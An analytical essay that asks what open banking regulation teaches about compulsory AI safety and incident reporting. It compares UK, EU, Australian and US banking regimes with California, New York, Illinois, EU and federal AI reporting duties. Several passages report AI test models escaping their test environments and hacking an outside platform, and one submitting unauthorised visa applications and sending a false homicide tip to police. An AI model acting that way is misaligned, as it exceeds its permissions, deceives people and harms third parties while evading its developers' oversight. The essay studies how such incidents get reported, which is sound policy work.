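# What Open Banking Teaches About Compulsory AI Safety Reporting

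## What open banking laws required

Under open banking, banks share a customer's account data with another firm, at the customer's request, through a common technical interface. A budgeting app can use the data to show balances from several banks on one screen, and a lender can use it to check an applicant's income against actual payments instead of paper statements. By November 2024, 60 jurisdictions had passed laws enabling open banking or the broader open finance, according to a count cited in the Australian Treasury's *Pro-competition market enabling infrastructure* (2025). The firm that must share the data, usually a bank, is called the data holder. The authorised firm that receives the data and builds a service on it is called the data recipient.

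More recently, lawmakers in the European Union and several US states have required AI developers to document their models, report incidents or admit outside evaluators, depending on the law. Open banking has a longer record and relies on similar compulsion. In both cases, a government orders firms to hand over information they hold, and somebody has to specify exactly what information and in what form.

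### Why regulators wanted banks to share

The British version grew out of an inquiry into personal current accounts and small-business banking, which the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, began in November 2014. Few customers shopped around or switched, and those who tried found banks hard to compare. The market shares of the four largest banks had barely moved, according to Kirstin Baker's *Open Banking Lessons Learned Review* (2022), a report on the CMA's handling of the project. Metro Bank, which received its licence in 2010, was the first new high-street bank in more than a century, according to Brown's *The UK's Midata and Open Banking programmes*. The CMA concluded in August 2016 that the older and larger banks did not have to compete hard enough for business, while smaller and newer ones struggled to grow.

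Account data matters here because the best account for a person depends on how they use it. An account with no monthly fee can still be expensive for someone who goes overdrawn every month, and a comparison site needs the transaction history to work that out. A lender needs much the same history to judge whether an applicant can repay. The customer's existing bank has this history and its competitors do not, which gives that bank an advantage that has little to do with the quality of its service.

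Customers could pass their data on before the law intervened, but only in clumsy ways. From 2011 the UK government ran a voluntary scheme called Midata, in which participating banks let customers download their transaction history and upload it to a price comparison website. GoCompare launched the first tool that accepted these files in March 2015. The CMA found that usage stayed very low. Each file was a one-off snapshot, and customers could edit it before passing it on, which made it useless for credit scoring. Brown points out that banks could have digitally signed the file to prove that nobody had altered it, but it seems no one considered this.

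The other workaround was screen scraping. The customer gives a firm their online banking username and password, and the firm's software logs in as the customer and copies the data. In the United States, open banking grew quickly on this method, years before any rule compelled banks to share data. A scraping service could fail when a bank changed its website, and the Australian Treasury reports complaints of disruption lasting days or weeks. Some banks blocked the software on security grounds. Customers who shared a password were breaking their bank's terms and, in Australia, risked losing some of their protection under the electronic payments code. A firm with the password could also collect far more data than its service needed.

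### One data request, step by step

An application programming interface (API) makes the shared password unnecessary. It is a fixed way for one computer system to request data or actions from another. The bank publishes a set of web addresses, each for one kind of data, and another firm's software sends requests to them in a prescribed form. In the UK, the *Account and Transaction API Profile* from Open Banking Limited, the company that developed the technical standard, describes the whole sequence. Suppose a customer of AlphaBank, the fictional bank in the standard's examples, wants a budgeting app to read their current account.

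The company behind the app must be accredited, or officially approved, before it can request customers' data. Accreditation usually depends on checks of the company's security and conduct. Approved firms appear in a register or directory, so a bank can tell a legitimate recipient from an impostor without investigating each company itself.

The customer first agrees in the app to share certain data. The app's server then connects to AlphaBank's server, each verifies the other's identity, and the app's server submits a record of the consent. The record contains a list of permissions, the span of past transactions that the app may see and an optional expiry date. One permission code covers balances and another covers direct debits, while transactions need at least two codes, one for the level of detail and one for the direction of the money, in or out. The bank must reject a request for transactions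 that leaves out the direction. If the record is in order, AlphaBank returns an identifier for it and marks the consent as awaiting authorisation. At this stage, the bank has only the app company's claim that the customer agreed.

To verify the claim, the budgeting app sends the customer to AlphaBank's website or app, where the bank checks their identity. (In a variant, the customer approves the request on a separate device.) AlphaBank displays the consent that the budgeting app lodged. The customer chooses which accounts it will cover, but must otherwise accept or refuse it as a whole. AlphaBank then sends the customer back to the budgeting app with a code, which the app's server exchanges for an access token, a string of characters that it attaches to later requests as proof of permission. The budgeting company never sees the customer's password.

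The app can now ask for data. Its first call is always to the address ending in /accounts, which returns an identifier for each account the customer selected. It next requests the transactions for one of those accounts or, where the bank offers the option, for all of them in bulk. If the app lacks permission for transactions, it gets an error code and no data. Otherwise it receives a set of records, each laid out according to a schema: the list of fields in a record, with the meaning and permitted format of each. The sample reply in Open Banking Limited's *Transactions* includes a payment for gas. These are some of its fields:

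| Field | Value in the sample | What the schema requires |
|---|---|---|
| AccountId | 31820 | Mandatory; up to 40 characters |
| TransactionId | 567 | Optional; up to 210 characters |
| Amount | 100.00 | Mandatory; up to 13 digits, then up to five decimal places |
| Currency | GBP | Mandatory; three capital letters from an international list |
| CreditDebitIndicator | Debit | Mandatory; a value from a fixed list |
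| Status | BOOK | Mandatory; a value from a fixed list |
| BookingDateTime | 2017-05-02T14:22:09+00:00 | Mandatory; international date and time format |
| TransactionInformation | Paid the gas bill | Optional; free text of up to 500 characters |

A budgeting app can file this payment under household bills without a person reading it, and the same code will work on records from any bank that follows the schema. The definitions matter as much as the formats. BookingDateTime, for example, is when the bank posted the payment to the account, which may not be the day the customer paid. If a bank's systems don't store the time of day, the bank enters midnight. The free-text description can reveal details about other people, so the bank releases it only if the customer has granted the more detailed level of access.

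Every transaction is expected to carry at least one code for its type, such as a direct debit, but the schema doesn't enforce this because the rule would have complicated the format. The date or amount of a pending payment can also change after a bank has sent the record. Earlier versions of the standard had no explicit marker for records that could change, so data recipients had to infer this from the Status field. Version 3.1.5 made the rule explicit and added a field for payments that were already on the books but could still change.

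The usual way to check that AlphaBank has built all this correctly is a conformance test, which compares an interface with the written standard. Open Banking Limited supplies software that sends many trial requests to a bank's interface and compares the replies, including the error codes, with the specification. According to Open Banking Limited's *Functional Conformance*, the bank then submits a list of the addresses and fields it has implemented and a log of every test, each with a pass or fail mark and a link to the relevant part of the specification. Separate tests cover security, and checklists cover the customer's experience and the running of the service.

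Open Banking Limited's *Dedicated Interface Requirements* (2025) acknowledges some of the limits of conformance certification. An interface can return a success code even when the data it sends is missing, badly formed or wrong. Open Banking Limited normally requires certification of the live system rather than a test copy, which reduces that risk. A regulator may still ask for more evidence than a certificate before it accepts that a bank has followed the standard.

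### What each regime compelled

**United Kingdom.** The CMA's *Retail Banking Market Investigation Order 2017*, made on 2 February 2017, imposed open banking duties on nine named banking groups. The duties applied to Royal Bank of Scotland (now NatWest), Lloyds, Barclays, HSBC, Nationwide and Santander across Great Britain and Northern Ireland, and to Danske, Bank of Ireland and AIB in Northern Ireland only.

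The duties took effect in two stages. From 31 March 2017 the nine had to publish information about themselves, but not about individual customers, such as branch and cash machine locations, prices, charges and eligibility criteria. From 13 January 2018 they had to make transaction data available for personal current accounts and for the business accounts of firms with a turnover below £6.5 million. The second stage also covered "write" access, which lets an outside firm start a payment for a customer who has explicitly consented. Banks could not charge for either kind of access. The Order also made them set up and fund a body to write the common standards. The Order has no general end date, and the nine remain bound by it.

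**European Union.** The second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), dates from November 2015, and member states had to apply it from 13 January 2018. It gives customers a right to use services that read their payment accounts, as long as those accounts are accessible online. The service needs the customer's explicit consent, may read only the accounts the customer has designated, and may use the data only for the service the customer requested. The bank must treat requests from such a service without discrimination, unless it has objective reasons to do otherwise. It also cannot insist on a contract with the service first, since it could otherwise delay access by negotiating indefinitely.

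PSD2 covered more firms than the CMA's Order but prescribed less. In the UK it applied to all providers of online payment accounts, as the CMA's *Banking Providers Roadmap Completion Decision* explains, while the Order applied to nine. The Order required those nine to agree on one common interface, but PSD2 had no such requirement. A British bank outside the nine therefore had to give data recipients access but did not have to use the same API as other banks.

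Australia's Consumer Data Right is a general law on sharing customer data, and banking was the first industry it covered. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) wrote the detailed rules, which took effect on 6 February 2020. It also accredits data recipients, keeps a register of them and enforces compliance. The four major banks (ANZ, Commonwealth Bank, NAB and Westpac) were the first banks covered. They had been publishing standardised product information since July 2019, according to the ACCC (2020).

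Sharing of customers' own data began on 1 July 2020 with deposit and transaction accounts and credit and debit cards. Home loans, investment loans, personal loans and joint accounts were to follow on 1 November, and other deposit-taking institutions over the coming year. The ACCC's *Consumer Data Right goes live for data sharing* (2020) records that only two accredited data recipients were ready to receive data on the first day, though another 39 firms had begun the accreditation process. A bank must share a customer's data when the customer directs it to, but only with accredited firms and, under certain conditions, with others such as those firms' representatives.

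**United States.** Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, gives consumers a right to their own financial data, subject to rules from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The CFPB's main rule, *Required Rulemaking on Personal Financial Data Rights*, issued in October 2024, covers banks and credit unions, except certain small ones, as well as card issuers and other payment firms. They must supply data on transactions, costs, charges and usage in a standardised, machine-readable format, without charging a fee. A bank cannot meet this duty through screen scraping, in which outside firms log in with customers' passwords.

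The American rule, issued by the CFPB, limits each authorisation to one year, after which the data recipient must ask the customer again, whereas the UK standard makes an expiry date optional and allows access to continue indefinitely. Recipients must also certify that they will collect and use only the data reasonably needed for the service the customer requested, and the rule does not count targeted advertising or selling the data as part of that need. As issued, the rule set compliance dates from 1 April 2026 to 1 April 2030 for different groups of data holders, but a federal court has since barred the CFPB from enforcing it while the bureau reconsiders it, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026).

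**India and Brazil.** In 2016, India's central bank issued rules for account aggregators, licensed intermediaries that carry a customer's financial records from one firm to another with the customer's consent. Brazil adopted rules in 2020 that required its largest banking groups to take part in open banking, and they began sharing customers' data in 2021.

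## What AI developers must report today

An open banking law mainly requires a bank to answer each authorised request for a customer's data. AI laws can impose up to three separate duties on one company at once.

Developers must document what a model is for, how they tested it and what the tests found. They must do this when they release a model or by a set date. Because developers write the document themselves, it covers only the risks they thought to examine.

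Incident reporting laws give AI developers hours or days to tell an authority about an incident. Each law has its own definition, but an incident is broadly an event involving an AI model that caused harm or broke a safety limit. If a year passes without reports, the authority can't tell whether there were no incidents or nobody noticed them.

A duty to give access lets someone outside the company test the model. The permissions, tools and information this evaluator receives are called evaluation access. This duty resembles open banking more than the other duties do, because the outsider decides what to ask and the company's system has to respond.

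The legal wording makes these duties easy to confuse. California, for example, requires large developers to publish how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. This is a documentation duty, so a company that involved no outside evaluators can comply by publishing that fact.

For each duty, a law must also specify what form the information takes, who receives it and when it is due. Together, these make up a reporting interface, the legal and technical channel through which a firm must hand over information.

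### The laws as of December 2026

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, came first. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, take effect on 1 January 2027.

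Three articles of the European Union's much broader AI Act of 2024 matter most here. Article 53 covers documentation of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Article 55 adds duties for such models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause large-scale harm. Article 73 covers incidents involving "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

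In October 2026, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force demanded that AI companies disclose incidents. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reproduces the task force's statement in full.

| Law or demand | Covers | Duties | Recipients | In effect | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Documentation, incidents | The public; Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
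| RAISE Act (New York) | Same thresholds | Documentation, incidents, registration | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for failing to register |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same thresholds | Documentation, incidents, registration, an auditor's access to company materials | The public; the state emergency management agency; the Attorney General | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
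| AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Documentation | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request; firms that build on the model; the public, for a summary of training content | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Testing and its documentation, incidents | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | As for Article 53 | As for Article 53 |
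| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Incidents | National market surveillance authorities | In practice with the high-risk rules: 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Set by each member state |
| Federal statement | All AI companies | Incidents | Not specified | 9 October 2026 | None stated |

### Three states with one template

The state laws share most of their definitions almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a common state-level model. Under each law, a company that trains or starts to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

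Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. The deadline for most incidents is 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk.

The CMA's open banking order named the nine banking groups it bound, but none of the state AI laws names a company, so each developer has to work out whether it qualifies. Outsiders may struggle to check, since companies need not publish how much computing power they used. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. The department must also consider whether people outside a company could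 verify that it meets them.

A computing threshold also leaves out any model that reaches dangerous capabilities with less training compute. SB 53 encourages frontier developers to report critical incidents involving such models, but does not require them to.

Another gap in the penalties is that California and New York require every frontier developer to report incidents but can fine only large ones for failing to do so. A well-funded start-up with a very large model and little revenue would therefore have to report incidents but would not face that fine. Few companies are likely to be in this position, since training such a model is expensive, but a new company might be in it for its first year or two.

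New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to register. A developer must file a disclosure statement with its business names, addresses, main owners and contact people before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. New York requires renewal every two years and Illinois every year, or sooner if the details change. New York will publish a list of the companies that have filed, which should make its coverage easier to see than California's. It will also divide the scheme's running costs among the large developers.

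New York's registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The Department of Financial Services runs it through its new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. A week later, the state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

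The New York office can write rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements, including information on what happened after an incident. California's Office of Emergency Services must set up the reporting channels, but SB 53 gives it no comparable power to add to what companies report. New York could therefore develop a detailed reporting schema without going back to its legislature, while California might need a new law to make one compulsory.

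Illinois goes furthest on outside scrutiny. It is the first state to require an annual independent audit of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor receives the materials, including unredacted documents, needed to check whether the company has met its transparency duties. This differs from access to evaluate models, because an auditor could finish the job by reading documents and interviewing staff without testing a model. The Illinois Attorney General alone enforces the act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

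PYMNTS's *New York Launches AI Safety Center Ahead of RAISE Act Deadline* (2026) reports that New York has set up a centre to carry out independent safety tests of frontier models. The RAISE Act gives the centre no right to access a company's systems or obtain an unreleased model. Developers can decide whether to allow either, unless another law or a contract requires them to.

### Reports on models still inside the company

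The state transparency reports are due when a company deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for use. A developer can use a new model internally for months before that, for instance to write code or run experiments, and the public may not know during that time that the model exists.

SB 53 covers this period separately by requiring large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including a model evading its developer's control.

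Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue finishes training such a model in January 2027 and releases it in June. It doesn't have to publish a transparency report on the model until June. If in February it assesses the risks of using the model internally, it must include that assessment in its next summary to California. It must also send similar summaries to New York and Illinois if their laws cover it. At release, it can publish one model card (a standard document describing a model) with the information all three states require.

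The summaries are due every three months by default. A developer in California can choose another "reasonable schedule" by informing the office in writing. In New York and Illinois, the authority has to agree to the change.

SB 53 sets no fields, method or minimum level of detail for the summaries, though it lists four items for the state's incident reporting form. The duty also depends on the assessments a company has made. A large developer can't ignore internal use, because its published framework must explain how it assesses and manages the risks from it, but the developer writes that framework itself. One company could send a page of general assurances and another a detailed account of its tests, and an official would have trouble comparing them.

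Outsiders will see very little of this material. The office must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027 the office must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about critical safety incidents. SB 53 does not require that report to cover the internal-use summaries, or even to state how many there were. New York's first annual report is due a year later and may include anything its office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

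Confidentiality has a reasonable purpose, since a summary might describe a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed, and developers would probably write less candidly for publication. But it also makes the quality of the summaries depend heavily on whether state officials have the expertise and time to question them.

### What the EU postponed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the AI Omnibus. It took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk rules would have applied. The main change, according to the National Law Review, delayed duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, were delayed from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

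Article 73 applies to providers of these systems, so the delay also affects incident reporting. A company selling recruitment software will in practice have to report incidents from December 2027. It will report to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident happened, so reports will be spread across many national authorities.

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the omnibus did not postpone them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding documents, evaluating models and fining providers. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the omnibus expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

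Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation up to date and hand it to the AI Office on request. They must also give information to firms that build products on their models and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements unless the model poses systemic risk. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no such exemption.

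Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The provider must test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would normally fall under Article 55 but not under any of the three state laws.

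The Commission may also access a general-purpose model through an API or other technical means to evaluate it under Article 92, and may appoint independent experts to do the work. None of the three state laws expressly gives an authority this power. The fines also differ in scale. A provider with €10 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of up to €300 million in the EU, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

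The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out in more detail how providers can meet Articles 53 and 55. It includes a documentation form and commits providers of the most capable models to send the AI Office a safety report on each one. Signing is voluntary, but the code has more force than an ordinary industry pledge because companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties and show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

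### The federal demand for disclosure

On 29 September 2026, the White House announced an executive order and an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Earlier that month, Axios found that a separate federal framework had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents caused by unreleased models (*Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026).

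On 8 October the AI company Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. Officials had processed none of them. Police in Philadelphia also said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide. The next day the Super Intelligence Force said that companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional".

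The statement cited no law that created the duty to report. It also did not define an incident, name a recipient or set out a form for reports, and Curi and colleagues found no explanation of how the government would enforce it. The companies may still feel pressure to comply, because they depend on the government for contracts and goodwill. But a company that wanted to comply would have to guess what counted as an incident, such as whether to report a model's unwanted email to a stranger.

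The state definitions are also narrow. SB 53 mostly limits critical safety incidents to those involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, with an exception for some models that deceive their own developers, so the twenty unprocessed visa applications would probably not qualify.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, would build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and other problems. According to a White House account, the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. President Trump has called the companies' accord "morally binding", which suggests that it is not legally binding.

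Industry might end up writing some of the standards. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that, under the White House plan, the task force's chair may allow companies to form a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security. In November the task force also recommended at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity incidents in good faith. *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes this as part of a plan to help companies hit by AI-driven cyberattacks. The flexibility would therefore do little for an AI developer reporting its own model's misconduct, unless that misconduct also involved a cybersecurity incident.

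A voluntary federal process could still gain legal force through state law. SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are roughly equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer may then choose to follow the federal standard instead, but if it fails to meet that standard, it violates California law, even if the federal document carries no penalty.

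New York has a similar provision but requires the developer to send the state a copy of each federal report. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if the substitute also requires independent audits. The October statement is almost certainly too vague for any state to designate, but the system Michael is building could qualify if it includes written definitions and deadlines.

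## Does the comparison hold?

Several authors have used open banking as a precedent for AI policy, but mostly not for safety reporting. In *Protocols and Power*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) cite the security of an American open banking API as a model for letting people move an AI application's memory of them to another service. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) lists the UK's open banking standard among efforts to make rival services work together.

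*Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It proposes a machine-readable "nutrition label" for AI systems, with fields for bias, energy use and the origin of training data. One sentence cites PSD2 and the UK standard as cases where the law required compatible APIs, but PSD2 did not require a common interface. The paper doesn't examine how either regime turned out.

Nobody appears to have set out the full argument from open banking to AI safety reporting, so the version below is new:

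1. The law compels firms to release information they would rather keep.
2. Those firms know the technology better than the regulator does.
3. The information must follow a common format.
4. The information has value only if someone uses it.

If all four premises hold in both fields, open banking's record should help predict how AI reporting will go. But Bowman (2021) warned in *Why Data Interoperability Is Harder Than It Looks* that enthusiasts gloss over open banking's difficulties and may apply it too broadly.

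### Testing the premises

British banks had some reason to share data voluntarily, because a bank that supplied data to many useful apps could stay at the centre of its customers' finances. Brown finds that they still did not build APIs until the regulator required it, although some banks abroad already had. Even when required to share data, most banks do the minimum. API Evangelist (2026), a commentator's website, looked at fifty Australian banks and found only two that offered developers anything beyond the mandated interface.

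AI developers seem more willing to disclose. In late July 2026, two models OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI revealed this itself, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). California had not required OpenAI to report the hack, which state officials said fell below SB 53's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked the state to extend it to models still in training or evaluation.

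This is evidence against the first premise, but OpenAI had little to gain from silence when Hugging Face could have gone public. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) also notes that nobody had discovered or disclosed the incidents at other firms until the OpenAI case prompted developers to look. The duty OpenAI proposed covers only conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, which would probably leave out the visa applications from Anthropic's model. Developers will sometimes volunteer bad news, but they would still rather choose what to release and when.

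The second premise, that firms know more than the regulator, held in banking. Brown describes long-standing doubts that competition authorities have the technical resources to oversee such remedies. The UK Treasury's 2015 working group on an open banking standard drew on the industry's knowledge, but this gave banks a great deal of influence. One co-chair of its steering committee came from Barclays, and seven of the other thirteen members came from banks.

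California also relies on the industry's expertise and has public bodies check the results. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) examines this approach in detail.

However, a bank knows what is in a customer's account, while an AI developer may not know what its model did last month. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says that an Anthropic model sent its false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but the company did not detect this until late September. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. A duty to report therefore achieves little unless developers also have to look for incidents.

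A common format matters less in AI safety reporting than in open banking. A budgeting app can break if a bank leaves out one mandatory field, but an official can read twenty incident reports in twenty different formats. AI can also classify the reports afterwards. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested models on five schemes for classifying incidents. On three of them, several models agreed with human classifiers at least as well as the humans agreed with each other. After researchers refined the prompts, one model reached that level on all five, though on a small pilot sample.

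For incident reports, agreeing on what to include matters more than agreeing on a layout, because no classifier can recover a fact that the developer left out. CounselStack's copy of SB 53 lists the four items on California's incident form: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. None of these specifically covers which safeguard failed or how long the problem went unnoticed.

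A common format also doesn't guarantee that a report is true. Wasi and colleagues point out that a digital signature can show that nobody altered a test score after signing, but not that the developer ran a fair test. Conformance tests in banking have much the same limit. For AI, Wasi and colleagues propose that independent auditors rerun the developer's tests on the same data.

The fourth premise is too strong for AI. An open banking interface that nobody uses costs money and does almost no good, but an unread safety report may still help, because a company that has to write down its tests may run them more carefully. Most of a report's value still depends on people reading it. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU does not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry.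 Another developer could therefore make the same mistake even though the authorities already have a report explaining how to avoid it.

### Who asks and who gains

Open banking relies on users to expose poor data, which is a weak model for AI incident reporting. Bank customers share their data to get something they want, such as a working budgeting app, so if the bank sends bad data, the app fails and somebody complains. Nobody outside an AI company is waiting for a particular incident report, so a vague or missing one may go unnoticed.

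The developer also takes a legal risk. Hoefer observes that a candid report may record what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, all of which could help someone suing or prosecuting the company. This risk strengthens the lesson that firms do the minimum when compelled. It could also reverse the lesson that richer data is more useful. A bank takes on little extra legal risk by adding a transaction code to a record, but an AI developer required to answer more questions about fault may send them all to its lawyers and end up saying less, unless the law protects candid answers.

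Evaluation access is different, because an outside evaluator notices when it doesn't work. Open banking's experience with slow, incomplete or unreliable access should apply fairly directly to the duty to provide it.

### How many reports, and from how many firms

Millions of UK consumers now share bank data, according to PYMNTS's *Former UK Open Banking Head Urges US to Learn Its Playbook*. With that much traffic, a regulator can measure a bank's error rate or response time every day.

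Serious AI incidents are much rarer, though perhaps less rare than they seemed a year ago. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The number also depends on how one counts. Anthropic's 20 visa applications could count as one incident or 20, and Sidhu and colleagues list how to treat repeated failures among the field's open problems.

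Even a few dozen reports a year would be too few for the performance statistics that work in banking. A regulator that receives thirty reports a year would probably do better to spend money on two good investigators than on an API. This would change if the law also covered near misses, events that could foreseeably have become incidents but did not. There could be thousands of those, and officials would need structured records to find patterns in them.

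The number of firms also matters. Australia required more than a hundred data holders to share data, while only a few companies develop frontier models. Suppose 100 banks share data with 50 recipients. Without a common format, connecting all of them could take 5,000 integrations (100 × 50). With one, each firm builds to the standard once, for a total of 150. Six developers reporting to four authorities would need up to 24 integrations without a common format and 10 with one. The format would still save work, but not enough to justify a standards body as large as Britain's.

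Having few developers also makes anonymity harder. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents involving AI agents, recommends replacing narrative text with categories broad enough for each to contain several reports. With six developers, a category might have to be so broad that readers would learn almost nothing from it. The danger that large firms will dominate standard-setting also applies to AI, and is probably greater there because there are fewer small firms to object.

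But a small group can share information without an elaborate system. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities, although it is unclear how they use the agreement.

The number of reporting firms could still rise. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, because a developer that releases a model for anyone to download can't easily observe what happens next. If lawmakers extended the duty to companies that deploy models, thousands of firms could have to report, and the case for a common format would be nearly as strong as it was in open banking.

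### Changing models and dangerous details

A payment has an amount, a currency and a date, and those fields are unlikely to change next year. Developers replace AI models within months, and the useful questions to ask about them change too. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a classification scheme from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If it sorted incidents by technology, it would now put most of them under "other". Revising the scheme regularly would fix that but make it harder to compare years.

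Change overhead, the recurring cost of assessing, building and testing each revision of a standard, is therefore likely to be a bigger problem in AI than in banking. Wasi and colleagues acknowledge that frequent updates can cause "compliance fatigue". They suggest issuing major versions several years apart, with optional modules that can change faster. This seems sensible for incident reports, since the date, the harm and how someone discovered the problem will still matter after the technology changes. Open banking's practice of specifying every field in detail is less suited to descriptions of a model or its tests.

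A leaked account record mainly hurts the people named in it, but a detailed AI incident report could show a reader how to repeat the attack. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, and officials must weigh trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security before passing one to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies. Even those recipients may get redacted versions (CalMatters, 2025).

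One of open banking's main lessons is to give many authorised recipients access to data, since each can build another service. Access to a sensitive AI incident report should instead be narrow, because each additional reader could leak it. Open banking's permission codes are still useful for controlling access, as they let two recipients see different versions of the same record. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests something similar for AI incidents, with the level of detail depending on whether the report is for publication, for reproducing the failure or for a court case.

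### Aviation and cybersecurity as rival models

Aviation is the more popular comparison, and its most useful feature may be who receives the reports. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the US space agency, NASA, runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System on behalf of the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots and air traffic controllers can therefore report a near miss to a body that does not regulate them. They need not fear discipline unless they were grossly negligent, according to *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025).

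This addresses the legal risk to the reporter, a problem open banking never had to solve. It is also a better guide than open banking to near misses, for which Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system in AI. But a pilot who reports a mistake is an individual, while the AI laws mainly require reports from companies, which have shareholders and lawyers. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that AI also lacks the specialist investigators who study aviation accidents. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that without separate operators, regulators and investigators, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

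Mandatory cyber incident reporting offers a way to handle uncertainty. The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022, which covers sectors such as energy and health, requires an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. A firm can therefore report an incident before it understands what happened, but must explain it later. SB 53 allows an AI developer to amend its initial report if it learns more, but doesn't require it to.

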